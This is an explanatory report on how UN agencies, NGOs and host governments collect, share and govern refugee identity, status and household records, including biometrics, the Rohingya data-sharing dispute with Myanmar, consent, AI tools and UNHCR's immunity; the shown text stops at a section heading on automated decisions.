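# Refugee identity, work-permit and household records in AI systems: consent, data protection and governance

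## What a refugee file contains, who keeps it and where AI is used

A refugee file is the set of records an organisation keeps on a displaced person or household. It covers identity, legal status, family members, needs, interviews and aid received. Governments, United Nations agencies and charities hold such files on tens of millions of people, and they increasingly use software to match fingerprints, flag odd entries, or search and summarise text. The files bring together an unusual amount of information. One file may contain the address a bank would hold and the permit details an employer would hold, along with the children's fingerprints and the reason the family fled.

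Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is a person outside their own country who cannot or will not return because of a well-founded fear of persecution for their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Many states also protect people who flee war or general violence. An asylum-seeker has asked for protection and is waiting for a decision. *Global Trends* (2026), the yearly statistical report of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), counted 41.6 million refugees and almost 9 million asylum-seekers at the end of 2025. About 6 million of the refugees were Palestinians under the mandate of a separate UN agency, UNRWA.

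### From registration to a decision

A file normally begins at registration. An official or aid worker interviews the household, records names, dates of birth and family ties, takes photographs and often fingerprints or iris scans, and notes anyone who needs particular help, such as a child travelling alone. The host country is ultimately responsible for registration. UNEG (2017), the UN's network of evaluation offices, reports that some governments run registration alone, others run it with UNHCR's support, and in some countries UNHCR leads it. Being registered can protect a person from forced return and arbitrary arrest, according to UNHCR's *Registration and identity management*.

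Refugee status determination (RSD), which is separate from registration, establishes whether someone is legally a refugee. A caseworker interviews the applicant, weighs the account against what is known of the country of origin and writes a decision. States normally do this, but UNHCR decides where no fair and efficient national system exists. UNHCR's *Status determination* (2026) reports that the agency did so for 33,900 people in 37 such countries in 2025. The wait from registration to a first decision averaged 364 days across 63 countries. In Colombia it was 1,096 days, which was shorter than before. Large groups do not go through the individual procedure. In 2025, UNHCR counted 945,600 people who gained recognition through group procedures and 930,100 grants of temporary protection.

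A few refugees then move to a third country through resettlement. UNHCR selects and submits the case, and the receiving state makes its own decision. About 81,800 people arrived through resettlement or sponsorship in 2025, less than half the 2024 number, while UNHCR estimated that 2.9 million people needed resettlement. Most other refugees stay for years where they first found safety, so permission to work there is important. UNHCR's *Global Report 2025* (2026) found that 80% of refugees and asylum-seekers across 101 reporting countries had the right to decent work. People with this legal right may still need a permit, and UNHCR lists complex permit procedures among the practical barriers. Ethiopia issued over 48,000 residence, work and business permits under its Right to Work Directive.

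### What the records hold

The identity part of a file contains copies of passports or birth certificates if the family still has them, the card or certificate that the host state or UNHCR issued, photographs, and biometrics. Biometrics are measurements of the body that software can compare, mainly fingerprints, irises and faces.

The legal status record shows the basis on which a person may stay, whether they may work, and until what date. It often has only a few fields, such as a category, a permit number and an expiry date. Employers, banks and police officers act on those fields without seeing the interviews behind them.

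Household data take up more of the file, listing who lives together and how they are related, who is pregnant, disabled or old, what the family earns and which aid it has received. Aid agencies need these details because they often give food and cash to households, and one member, or a neighbour the family has named, collects for the whole household.

In data-protection law, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the expiry date of a work permit counts even if the entry shows only a case number. The controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data, such as UNHCR when it decides to take iris scans at registration. A company that stores those scans on UNHCR's instructions is a processor. Pseudonymised data can be tied to a person only with separately held information. An example is a list of households in which codes replace the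 names and the registration office keeps the key. Anonymous data, such as the total of 300,000 new registrations in Egypt in 2025, can no longer reasonably be tied to anyone.

The boundary between the last two is less firm than the definitions suggest. Quasi-identifiers, such as family size or date of arrival, do not identify anyone by name, but a family of eleven that reached a small camp on a known day is easy to find. These details matter because registration data are also used for research. The Joint Data Center's *Enhancing UNHCR's global registration system* describes how UNHCR moves records into an internal library, where staff can anonymise them before releasing them to outsiders.

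### Who keeps the files

UNHCR holds what the Joint Data Center calls the largest and most comprehensive dataset on refugees and asylum-seekers in the world. Its systems are collectively called PRIMES (Population Registration and Identity Management Eco-System). UNHCR's *Registration tools* describes the parts of PRIMES. The main one is proGres, a case database that dates from 2003 and now runs as one central web application. It holds the registration record and much of what follows, including status determination, protection work, documents and cash assistance. UNHCR can give partners, including host governments, access to it.

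UNHCR began rolling out BIMS, the Biometric Identity Management System, in 2015. It stores ten fingerprints, both irises and a facial photograph for people aged five or older. An office can compare a new arrival with records from every other site that uses the system to check whether the person is already registered, a process called deduplication. In the Middle East, the agency also uses a commercial iris system, IrisGuard, which lets refugees pay in a camp supermarket or withdraw cash from a bank machine by looking into a scanner. The organisations involved with the file therefore also include a bank and a supplier.

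The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, has its own database, SCOPE, which links people and households to the food, cash or vouchers due to them. Many of these people are not refugees, since WFP also feeds people in their own countries. SCOPE and PRIMES can exchange data. UNHCR reports that the two agencies shared a caseload of more than 10 million people in 44 countries in 2025. In 16 of the 44, staff of WFP and its partners checked or managed distributions with a UNHCR program called the Global Distribution Tool. The tool can take its lists from proGres and use BIMS to confirm the identity of the person collecting aid.

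Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) keep their own files on legal aid, health or child protection, and see parts of UNHCR's. One way they do so is through RAIS, a web platform for tracking assistance that lets partners without direct access to proGres coordinate aid and refer cases. Several major donors require its use, even for money that does not pass through UNHCR. Governments also receive copies of records for resettlement. Biometric Update's *DHS to store tens of thousands of refugee biometric records from UNHCR* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security keeps the biometrics of everyone UNHCR refers to it, including people who never reach the United States. Governments are also taking over the refugee register from UNHCR, most recently in Iraq, as Biometric Update has reported.

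No single figure gives the total size of these records. UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* says the agency helped to register 1.9 million refugees and asylum-seekers individually across 88 countries in 2025, down from 2.7 million the year before. Jefferies, who heads UNHCR's work on biometrics, put the total number of people in the registration database at 19,072,007 on 25 September 2024, of whom 83% had a photograph on file. The newest published total for biometrics dates from early 2024, when Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric program facilitates cash aid delivery to 39K Afghan returnees* put enrolment in BIMS at 13 million or more. A July 2026 Biometric Update report on UNHCR and face biometrics says that BIMS, IrisGuard or both operate in over 95 countries, but gives no new count of people.

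### Where AI is used

Most public information about the use of AI on refugee files concerns UNHCR. Its *AI Approach* of August 2025 listed the tools the agency was building or using (UNHCR, 2025), and an explainer published in July 2026 updates part of that list (UNHCR, 2026). Some of the tools directly process personal records. Others process only guidance, reports or anonymised notes, so a fault in them is much less likely to expose an individual.

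| Function | What goes in | State at the latest account |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint and iris matching | Live scans and stored biometrics | Live in over 95 countries (Biometric Update, July 2026) |
| Face matching for remote checks | Photographs | Planned; use for deduplication under consideration (Biometric Update, July 2026) |
| Anomaly detection | Registration, aid and resettlement data | In use (UNHCR, August 2025) |
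| Interview transcription | Recordings of interviews | In development, including a model for Sorani Kurdish in Iraq (UNHCR, August 2025) |
| Analysis of delays in RSD | Records of how cases move through the procedure | In development (UNHCR, August 2025) |
| Analysis of feedback | Anonymised interviews and group discussions | In development (UNHCR, August 2025) |
| SHAPE, a staff assistant | Databases, guidance, country documents, field reports | Live (UNHCR, July 2026) |
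| Assistant on public help pages | Questions from refugees | Planned (UNHCR, July 2026) |
| Assistant in the Digital Gateway, an online portal | Questions and account details | In development (UNHCR, July 2026) |
| Reading of identity documents | Passports, cards, certificates | Not on UNHCR's 2025 list |

The status of two tools in the table is unclear. UNHCR's 2025 document lists anomaly detection under a heading for tools that the agency is "designing and developing", but the text beneath it says that UNHCR "is using" such models to check records. UNHCR is probably running some version while continuing to work on it. The status of the Digital Gateway is even less clear. UNHCR's Global Data Service (2025) announced launches in Egypt, Indonesia, India and Iraq and a global roll-out in 2026, yet the July 2026 explainer still describes the portal as a product in development, and Biometric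 Update reported that month that "Gateways" were among the tools without funding. A refugee in Cairo may therefore already have an online account, but that doesn't mean that a language model is answering questions there.

UNHCR states that its RSD tool is meant to find bottlenecks, such as a shortage of interpreters for one language, and not to automate decisions on who is a refugee. Transcription could affect decisions more directly, because the interview record is evidence in the case. The agency conducts about 25,000 RSD interviews a year, averaging three hours each, and estimates that automatic transcription could save up to 25,000 staff hours. The transcription tool is still being built, and UNHCR names poor audio and interviews in several languages as obstacles. SHAPE, the staff assistant, helped to draft a strategy for Bangladesh, and people checked the data and the output. UNHCR doesn't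 mention individual case files among SHAPE's sources.

Funding cuts are pushing UNHCR towards more automation. Its funding fell by 24% in 2025 and its workforce by a third. Fewer staff now register refugees, and Jefferies told the July 2026 workshop that the organisation must move more contact online to lower its costs. One result is self-service. UNHCR's *Verification Reoriented* (2026) describes refugees in Gorom, South Sudan, confirming their presence at biometric kiosks without staff guidance. UNHCR says the kiosks themselves store no personal data.

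### Why a leak or an error costs a refugee more

A refugee can't change a leaked fingerprint the way a shop's customer can change a password, and the rest of the file may contain what a persecutor wants to know. UNHCR warns in an explainer that a leak through an AI tool could threaten lives by revealing someone's ethnicity, religion, legal status or reasons for seeking asylum. If the file names relatives who stayed behind, they are exposed too.

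An error in a refugee's file can be harder to correct than one in a citizen's. A citizen with a wrong birth date on record can usually go back to the office that issued the certificate. For a refugee, that office may belong to the government they fled, and the host country's file may be their only proof of identity. A wrong or missing status entry can lead to a refugee losing a job or being detained. UNHCR operations reported 33,400 refugees and asylum-seekers arrested or detained in 2025 over immigration control or legal status, and the rise was steepest where states had suspended asylum registration or where people lacked documents. Those figures do not show how many detentions began with a faulty record, and nobody appears to have counted them.

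Shared systems can also carry a mistake from one setting to another. If proGres lists the wrong household members, a food distribution list drawn from it may repeat the error. Such errors are now less likely to be caught because the funding cuts of 2025 substantially reduced UNHCR's capacity to verify that its data were accurate and up to date. Incomplete records can also exclude refugees from food aid. UNHCR made a biometric update compulsory in two camps in Bangladesh in 2023, and Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list* reported that Rohingya refugees who had not completed it lost their place on the food list.

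## Consent, and the other grounds for using a refugee's data

The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reported that 300 to 400 Rohingya refugee families in Bangladesh lost their place on the food list over a biometric update. Nobody physically forced them to be scanned, but because they refused, they lost their cooking fuel as well as their rations. Consent is one of several grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. Humanitarian organisations often rely on another, because few people who need aid can freely refuse consent.

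### Four conditions at a registration desk

UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and clear sign that a person agrees to the use of their data. The older definition, which UNHCR's *Guidance on the Protection of Personal Data of Persons of Concern* (2018) repeats, required free and informed agreement, expressed in words or by a clear action.

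Consent is free if someone can refuse, or later withdraw, without losing anything they need. A refugee who gets food only with a card, and the card only with an iris scan, does not have that choice. Wrongly believing that aid depends on registration can also leave a refugee feeling unable to refuse. In *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that biometric registration could make Rohingya refugees think their aid depended on it.

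Specific consent covers a stated use. Registration data has many uses, including issuing an identity card, compiling a food list, searching for duplicates, referring someone to a clinic and perhaps resettlement. One signature for all of them is not specific consent, so staff would have to ask about each use separately and let the refugee agree to some and refuse others.

Informed consent takes time, because someone must explain, in a language the person understands, who will receive the data, for what purpose and with what risks. According to UNHCR's *Operational Update Bangladesh* (2019), about 4,500 people a day were going through registration in Bangladesh in June 2019. UNHCR's *Bangladesh Refugee Emergency Factsheet* (2019) listed six registration sites in April. If there were still six in June, each handled an average of about 750 people a day, which left little time for explanation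 unless the sites had many desks.

The last condition, clarity, is the easiest to meet. A spoken "yes" is enough, but an officer who ticks the box without asking has not obtained consent. A database in which every entry reads "yes" is therefore weak evidence that the refugees understood the question or were free to refuse.

### Grounds other than consent

Paragraph 18 of the General Policy lets UNHCR use personal data on any of six grounds. Red Cross guidance for humanitarian organisations also has six, but the two lists differ slightly.

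| Ground | UNHCR | Red Cross guidance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes | Yes | A refugee agrees to appear in a fundraising leaflet |
| Contract with the person | Yes | Yes | Paying a refugee who works as an interpreter |
| Vital interests | Yes, and a child's best interests | Yes | Giving a clinic the details of an unconscious patient |
| Mandate or public interest | Yes, if the use is necessary for the mandate or "otherwise enables" it | Yes, if truly necessary for a task laid down in law | Drawing up a food distribution list |
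| Legitimate interest of the organisation | Yes, if overriding | Yes, unless the person's rights outweigh it | Scanning computers for viruses |
| Investigations and legal claims | Yes | Legal claims come under legitimate interest | Defending a lawsuit |
| Legal obligation | Not a separate ground | Yes | Reporting staff wages to a tax office |

Both lists allow an organisation to act without consent partly for practical reasons. Staff can't ask a missing person for permission to search for them, and they can't counsel everyone individually before the first food distribution to a large displaced population. The other reason is that people depend on the organisation for aid. Under the Red Cross guidance, if an organisation could not provide aid without a person's agreement, it cannot treat that agreement as consent. The guidance also recommends using a ground other than consent where new technology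 sends data through several companies and countries, because an individual can hardly judge the risks.

Critics fear that this takes away what little say refugees have. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) accepts that UNHCR may sometimes proceed without consent, such as in an emergency, but argues that such exceptions should not override the need for consent or a suitable alternative at registration. UNHCR's wording of the mandate ground is especially open to this objection, because a use can "enable" the mandate without being necessary to it. The Red Cross guidance, by contrast, expressly excludes uses that are only convenient.

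The argument against relying on consent is that refugees who sign out of need may wrongly think they had a choice, and staff may wrongly think the signature has dealt with the risk. An organisation that relies on its mandate instead has to justify its use of the data and answer for the result.

For food lists and basic registration, those who defend using data on grounds other than consent have the better argument, because asking a hungry person for permission adds nothing. Their argument is much weaker for uses that aid does not depend on. The clearest example is sending data to the government a refugee fled. An organisation can ask permission for such uses, accept a refusal and still provide the food.

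### What a refugee is owed without consent

Under paragraph 30 of the General Policy, UNHCR must explain at the time of collection which data it is collecting and why, how long it expects to keep them and who else will receive them. It must also tell people about their rights, whom to contact, and whether an automated decision will significantly affect them. If staff can't give all this information then, they must give it at the next practical opportunity.

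People may also object at any time, on legitimate grounds relating to their own situation. UNHCR can refuse an objection for several reasons, including "overriding operational needs and priorities", but it must record the refusal and send it to the person in writing.

In the Bangladesh dispute, UNHCR told Biometric Update that it reviews objections and counsels the people who raise them, to find out whether they face a specific protection risk. People without such a risk who still refuse can't get valid documents or food, although they keep access to shelter, schooling and health care. But a refugee representative told The Diplomat that clinics had turned away people with old documents. UNHCR's review found no grounds for treating the refusing families differently from others in the camp. The families said that they never received proper consent forms in Bangla or Rohingya, and that they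 feared their data would reach Myanmar.

UNHCR defends the rule as a way to prevent fraud and keep donors' confidence while money is short. Privacy International, a digital rights organisation, says that declining registration should never lead to a loss of services. The General Policy does not list a right to aid without biometrics, so the case for an alternative has to rely on paragraph 21, which limits data to what is necessary for the purpose. Many of the refusing families have lived in the camps since the early 1990s. Staff could check them against a photograph and an existing card, although this would be worse at detecting a second registration elsewhere. UNHCR and the government have enrolled 1.13 million people, so using a weaker check for 400 families seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of keeping them on the food list.

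### The Rohingya lists

Events since 2017 help explain the families' fear of Myanmar. More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority to whom Myanmar effectively denies citizenship, fled to Bangladesh after a military crackdown in August 2017. That November, Bangladesh and Myanmar agreed on a process for returning refugees, under which Bangladesh would send Myanmar their details to check. In January 2018 UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh, and in June they began registering refugees jointly.

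Staff collected fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of each family, its place of origin and its relatives overseas. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other services. UNHCR shared much of the data with Bangladesh. Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data for each person. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it did not help draw up the lists. It said the data in the lists sent from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration, in analogue form such as thumbprint images.

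Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 Rohingya refugees between September 2020 and March 2021, and spoke to 20 aid workers, lawyers, journalists and others who had observed or taken part in the registration. Of the 24 refugees, 23 said that staff had told them to register for the Smart Card to get aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Three of them learned after giving their data that it might be used for repatriation. Another found the box for sharing with Myanmar marked "yes" on his printed receipt, although nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one refugee who remembered being asked said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card".

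Myanmar had cleared 21 of the 24 for return. They found out afterwards and hid in other camps because they feared deportation. The names of 12 of them had gone onto lists in 2019, when the data came from the joint registration. The other nine cases are weaker evidence against UNHCR because Bangladesh had also run its own registration in 2017.

UNHCR rejected the findings in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), maintaining that staff asked about Myanmar separately and expressly, after counselling in the refugees' own languages. It says staff confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature, and that families who refused received the same services. UNHCR also had a reason to collect the information, since most Rohingya have no papers proving that they come from Myanmar, and a record of their former home could support a later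 claim to return.

These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the interviews can't show how often staff failed to ask. Myanmar had cleared about 42,000 people by then, roughly 5% of the names it had received, yet 21 of the 24 interviewees were among them. The sample therefore heavily over-represents people the transfer had already affected, and some were recalling a conversation from more than two years before. The receipt is firmer evidence, and it supports both accounts. It confirms that the form had a separate entry for Myanmar, as UNHCR says, but most refugees had no way to check which answer the officer had entered.

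UNHCR could settle part of the dispute by publishing the number who refused. It told Human Rights Watch only that the vast majority had agreed. Its public statements are also evidence against informed consent. In November 2018, after refugees had protested, a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said that Reuters had quoted this selectively, but admitted that a fuller explanation might have helped some refugees. Before signing the agreement with Bangladesh, it had made several risk assessments but not the full impact assessment that its policy required for transfers that could weaken data protection.

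In 2025 UNHCR told Biometric Update that it does not share Rohingya biometrics with Myanmar. This may be true of direct transfers, but the lists reached Myanmar through Bangladesh.

Myanmar has since worked through about half of the names. ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026) gives the foreign ministry's figures for the end of July 2026:

| Result | People |
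|---|---|
| Accepted as former residents of Rakhine state | 308,797 |
| Could not be verified | 113,507 |
| Accused of involvement in "terrorist activities" | 4,241 |
| Total checked, of 828,824 on the list | 426,545 |

The ministry said it would take back the verified group once security improved. The Arakan Army, an ethnic Rakhine force fighting the military, now controls much of Rakhine, and repatriation plans have so far failed. Bangladesh disputed Myanmar's figures three days later and asked for faster checks. It also promised to send data on Rohingya beyond the original list, according to BSS's *Dhaka rejects Myanmar’s erroneous statistics on Rohingyas* (2026). It wants Myanmar to include children born in the camps and people who fled after 2017, whom Bangladesh is now registering. A Bangladeshi minister said in November that return could not simply be a matter of force and that Myanmar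 must guarantee the refugees' safety and citizenship, as NewsNext's *Myanmar must ensure safe Rohingya return* (2026) reported.

The mass forced return that many refugees feared has not happened, and UNHCR said in 2021 that its monitoring had found no harm from the data sharing. But the accusation against 4,241 people harms them whether or not anyone returns. One man had already told Human Rights Watch that his name was on a Myanmar list of suspected militants, and that he thought Myanmar had cleared him for return in order to arrest him. The lists may also make it harder for the 113,507 people whom Myanmar could not verify to prove where they come from.

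Even a refugee who freely consented in 2018 agreed to share data with Myanmar's elected government, which the army overthrew in 2021. Human Rights Watch recommends that people be able to withdraw such consent. Withdrawal could stop further transfers, but it would not erase the copies Myanmar already holds.

### What refugees understood

Later fieldwork supports the refugees' complaint but complicates it. For *The ejajot of Rohingya refugees in the age of digital humanitarianism*, Hossain, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) held seven focus groups with refugees and staff of local charities, and six refugee volunteers interviewed 12 more refugees. Many participants had never heard the English phrase "informed consent". After the researchers explained it, participants recognised it as *ejajot*, a Rohingya word for permission given to someone you trust to treat your information correctly. None of the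 Rohingya participants felt that anyone had obtained their *ejajot*.

Yet participants did remember explanations from community leaders and charity staff. Some recalled hearing that registration would bring rations and speed up a future return, so at least some knew of a link with repatriation. Many also alleged that government and UNHCR representatives had informally warned people who resisted that they would lose rations, work in the camps or the chance to go back. If so, people could have received the counselling that UNHCR describes and still had no real choice.

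Hossain and colleagues had the impression that the missing *ejajot* was not a pressing concern for the people they met. They ask whether Human Rights Watch had set the bar too high, given how many people arrived and how quickly. The speed of the 2017 arrivals is a fair excuse for gaps in the first count, but a poor one for the question about Myanmar, because staff began asking it ten months later and did not need the answer to feed families.

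Evidence from other countries is thinner. In 2018, researchers held interviews and focus groups with 198 refugees in Lebanon, Jordan and Uganda, many of whom struggled to navigate the systems that collected their data. A refugee in Ethiopia's Hitsats camp told Global Voices that nobody had asked for consent before taking biometrics, and that most people had registered because they trusted UNHCR and the government. This is only one anonymous account, but people may agree because they trust an organisation, without knowing what it will do with their data, and a signature wouldn't show this. The Engine Room, a group that studies technology and social change, found that detailed research on humanitarian biometrics had not kept pace with their use.

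### Putting aid data into an AI tool

Most of the data that an AI tool might now use were collected before the tool existed. Paragraph 19 of the General Policy requires UNHCR to collect data for specified purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with them. Paragraph 20 then gives four kinds of compatible use:

- archiving
- statistical or scientific research
- accountability for UNHCR's actions
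- work that is necessary for long-term protection, assistance and the search for solutions, in line with UN or UNHCR rules

The list is open-ended, since compatible purposes only "include" these four. A model that estimates next year's shelter needs from household totals easily qualifies as statistics. Other uses are less clear. Caribou's *User Journey Through Humanitarian Identification Systems* considers AI for checking documents, matching biometrics, detecting fraud and improving data quality. A fraud flag on a particular household isn't statistics, because someone may act on it against that family. It doesn't fit neatly under accountability either, since that entry concerns UNHCR's conduct, not the refugee's. UNHCR would probably have to show that the tool was necessary for assistance.

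Training a language model on old interview notes is even harder to classify. Developing the model might count as research, but using it to summarise an applicant's case is operational work, and each use needs its own justification.

The fourth entry could cover a great deal, because UNHCR's whole mandate is to protect refugees and find solutions for them. Even the question about Myanmar might have qualified under it, since UNHCR regarded proof of former residence as a step towards return. Compatibility alone is therefore a weak safeguard. Necessity, an impact assessment and telling people about the new use are stronger limits. It is uncertain whether people would be told, though, because paragraph 30 ties notice to the moment of collection. Someone who registered in 2018 may never hear about a tool introduced in 2026 unless UNHCR makes the effort to tell them.

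A 2020 UNHCR guide, quoted by Human Rights Watch, sets a stricter standard for refugee status determination. Staff must ask for the applicant's consent again before disclosing information to a different third party, or before using it for a purpose the applicant did not know about and would not reasonably have expected. Few people who described their persecution to a caseworker in 2020 can have expected an outside company's language model to process the account, so under this standard UNHCR should ask them first.

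Paragraph 41 of the General Policy prohibits automated decisions without human review that seriously harm a person's interests. The exceptions are the person's consent, a contract with the person, and explicit authorisation in UN or UNHCR rules. If a family has to accept automated scoring to receive cash, its consent is no freer than consent to an iris scan, and the consent exception should not apply.

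### Children and relatives

One person often answers for a household. UNHCR said in a 2021 statement that staff confirmed each family's consent at least twice, but this doesn't show that they asked each adult. UNHCR's own definition requires consent from the person whose data are at stake, so a man can't consent for his wife or grown daughter. This matters most when family members have different interests. A woman may have her own reasons to keep her village or her relatives' names from the authorities, and she can't easily explain them while her husband is answering the questions.

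UNHCR (2021) reported that 51% of the 889,704 refugees in Cox's Bazar that June were children, or roughly 450,000. UNHCR uses the term "assent" for the views and willingness of a child who can't legally consent. Under the Red Cross guidance, staff should fully inform the parent or guardian, whose consent may be necessary, and take the child's own views into account. UNHCR can also rely on the child's best interests, which is a more honest basis than consent for fingerprinting a five-year-old.

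Fingerprints taken from children stay on file after they become adults. In *UNHCR and Biometrics*, Loiselle describes young Kenyans who were refused national identity cards at 18 because their childhood fingerprints were in the refugee database. A Rohingya child who was eight at registration in 2018 is now about 16, old enough to have a view on whether Myanmar should receive further data. Staff could ask for that view when a young person renews a card, as long as getting the card does not depend on the answer.

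Relatives who were not present at registration have even less say over their data. The registration of refugees in Bangladesh recorded family members overseas, who may not know that they appear in the file. If they don't know, they can't object, and the refugee who named them could not consent for them. UNHCR would need a ground other than consent for each of these entries, and a reason why recording the name is necessary.

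## Which data-protection and AI rules bind which organisation

A refugee's rights over a record depend on who holds it. Suppose a Somali woman lives in Kakuma, a refugee camp in north-western Kenya. UNHCR holds her registration record, and an NGO with its head office in Amsterdam keeps her family details to plan cash payments. A Kenyan charity has her legal-aid notes, and the Kenyan government has her status and identity number. If all four have her date of birth wrong, she must ask each of them to correct it, and she can take any of them except UNHCR to a regulator or a court.

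| Holder | Main rules | Who can enforce them from outside |
|---|---|---|
| UNHCR | Its own policies | Nobody, unless the UN waives its immunity |
| Amsterdam NGO | EU data law; Kenyan data law for its work there | Dutch and Kenyan regulators and courts |
| Kenyan charity | Kenyan data law; its contract with UNHCR | Kenya's regulator and courts; UNHCR, through the contract |
| Kenyan government | Kenya's constitution and data law | Kenya's regulator and courts |

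The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the NGO's work abroad because it covers any use of personal data in the context of an EU office's activities, wherever that use takes place and whatever the person's nationality. The woman in Kakuma can therefore complain to the Dutch regulator, which can order changes and impose fines of up to €20 million, or more for large companies. The case for applying the GDPR is weaker if the NGO's Kenyan branch is a separate legal body that makes its own decisions, as in many NGO federations.

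Her rights also depend on whose programme the NGO is working for. The NGO is the controller for its own cash payments and must answer her requests. If it only updates proGres on UNHCR's instructions, it is a processor. The GDPR still requires it to keep the data secure, but UNHCR decides whether she may see or delete them. According to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, a controller outside the GDPR does not come under it just by hiring a processor in the EU.

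The Kenyan charity has no immunity. A data protection agreement on the UN Partner Portal, a website for charities that work with UN agencies, refers to the data laws "applicable to the Partner", so a partner's own national law still matters. UNHCR's 2015 policy on refugees' data also covers data it passes to partners. UNHCR can enforce its contract with the charity, but the refugee is not a party to that contract.

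Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 binds public and private bodies, although it exempts uses necessary for national security or the public interest. That exemption is broad, but the Act has limited the government in practice. In October 2021 the High Court quashed the roll-out of the Huduma card, a new digital ID, because the government had not first carried out an impact assessment.

### If the host country is Jordan or Türkiye

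Jordan's first general data-protection law took effect in March 2024. It gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data. But the minister for the digital economy chairs the council that oversees the law, so a refugee who complained about a ministry would be asking one part of the government to rule on another.

Türkiye's data-protection law dates from 2016 and is modelled on the EU's older data directive. It lets people object to an adverse result that comes solely from automated analysis. But it exempts public bodies when they process data for preventive, protective or intelligence work on national security or public order, and a government could argue that this exemption covers much of migration control.

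Few refugees are likely to test these laws in court, because someone whose permit is up for renewal has good reason not to sue the state that renews it.

### What immunity protects and what it blocks

UNHCR is part of the United Nations, so the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects it. National courts can't hear a case against it unless the UN waives immunity, and officials can't search its premises or seize its property. Its archives, including all documents it owns or holds, are inviolable wherever they are. UNHCR can therefore argue that its files are protected even when a partner has them, but the partner's own staff and offices are not protected from a police search.

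UNHCR's immunity benefits refugees. Without it, a court in the host country could order UNHCR to hand over interview notes, and a government could use a lawsuit to find out who had accused it of torture. But the immunity also means that nobody outside the UN can make UNHCR correct a file or pay for the harm it caused.

To make up for this, the Convention requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes. National courts have not treated that duty as a condition of immunity. People harmed by cholera, which UN peacekeepers had brought to Haiti, sued the UN in the United States. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the UN was immune even if it had offered them no other way to settle their claims. A refugee who sued UNHCR after finding its complaints procedure inadequate would probably lose for the same reason.

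The UN could give refugees an independent judge and still protect the archives by setting up its own tribunal with power to make binding decisions, as it has for its employees. No government would need to see the files.

### Internal policies and the Review Committee

UN agencies write their own data-protection rules in place of statute, drawing on principles that a UN management committee adopted in 2018. The United Nations (2024) issued a policy to apply these principles in its Secretariat. UNHCR has its General Policy of 2022, and its 2015 policy remains in force, subordinate to the newer one. The agency is updating the 2015 policy, according to its *Data protection* page.

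Under UNHCR's General Policy, a refugee first complains to the Personal Data Controller, usually the senior official in charge of the data. If the answer is unsatisfactory, or none comes, the refugee can ask for redress. The Personal Data Protection Review Committee then makes a recommendation on the request, but the High Commissioner, who heads UNHCR, decides. The High Commissioner also appoints the committee's members. At least one must come from outside the agency, and none may come from its data protection office.

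If a refugee's complaint succeeds, UNHCR can explain how it used the data, provide a copy, correct or delete the data, stop using it, or apologise in writing. Under paragraph 58, it will "in no event" pay compensation or make a public statement. The policy sets no deadline for answering. It also treats refugees worse than UNHCR employees, who keep their right to challenge a decision through the UN's internal justice system if it affects their employment. Refugees have only whatever "amicable resolution" a separate UNHCR rule may offer.

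It isn't clear that the committee exists. Its provisions were to take effect for refugees by the end of 2023. Buyukyagcioglu and Maury, who presented the policy on a UNHCR blog, described a gradual introduction over three years. Yet in January 2026 UNHCR's data protection page still introduced the committee's work with the words "Once established", though the page may have been out of date. Paragraph 79 provides for information about the High Commissioner's decisions in a publishable form, but no decisions or case totals appear to be public. Without them, there is no way to know whether any refugee has won a correction through this route.

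### The same request under two sets of rules

On paper, a refugee has most of the same rights against UNHCR as against the Amsterdam NGO, but the deadlines, the grounds for refusal and what happens afterwards differ.

| Right | UNHCR's General Policy | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Information | At collection or the next practical opportunity | At collection, and again before a new use; usually within a month if someone else supplied the data |
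| Access | Yes, with no deadline | Yes, normally within a month, with a copy |
| Rectification | Inaccurate or incomplete data | Inaccurate or incomplete data |
| Deletion | If there is no basis or further need for the data; exceptions include archives and long-term protection | Similar grounds; exceptions include legal duties, archives and public-interest tasks |
| Objection | On legitimate personal grounds | Against uses based on public or legitimate interests; the controller must show compelling grounds to continue |
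| Freezing data during a dispute | Not listed as a right | Yes, in certain cases |
| Compensation | No | Yes, for material and non-material harm |

People whose data the NGO holds have an advantage because it must tell them about a new use. If the NGO collected family details for a food programme in 2018 and wants to run them through a fraud model in 2026, it must tell the families first. By contrast, UNHCR's policy ties the duty to inform people to the moment of collection, as the previous section explained.

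UNHCR can refuse a request on wider grounds than the NGO can. One is that the request is "obstructive to the purpose of processing", which could describe almost any serious objection to a fraud check. Overriding operational needs can justify refusing one person's objection. They also allow senior managers to limit rights for whole groups, as long as the limit is necessary and proportionate. Under the GDPR, an NGO can't set such a limit itself, because that requires legislation.

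UNHCR lists more data rights for its own employees than for refugees. Its privacy notice for staff (UNHCR, 2026) includes a right to have data frozen during a factual dispute and a right to human review of automated decisions. The General Policy lists neither among refugees' rights, although a mistaken automated decision could leave a refugee family without food.

### When software decides

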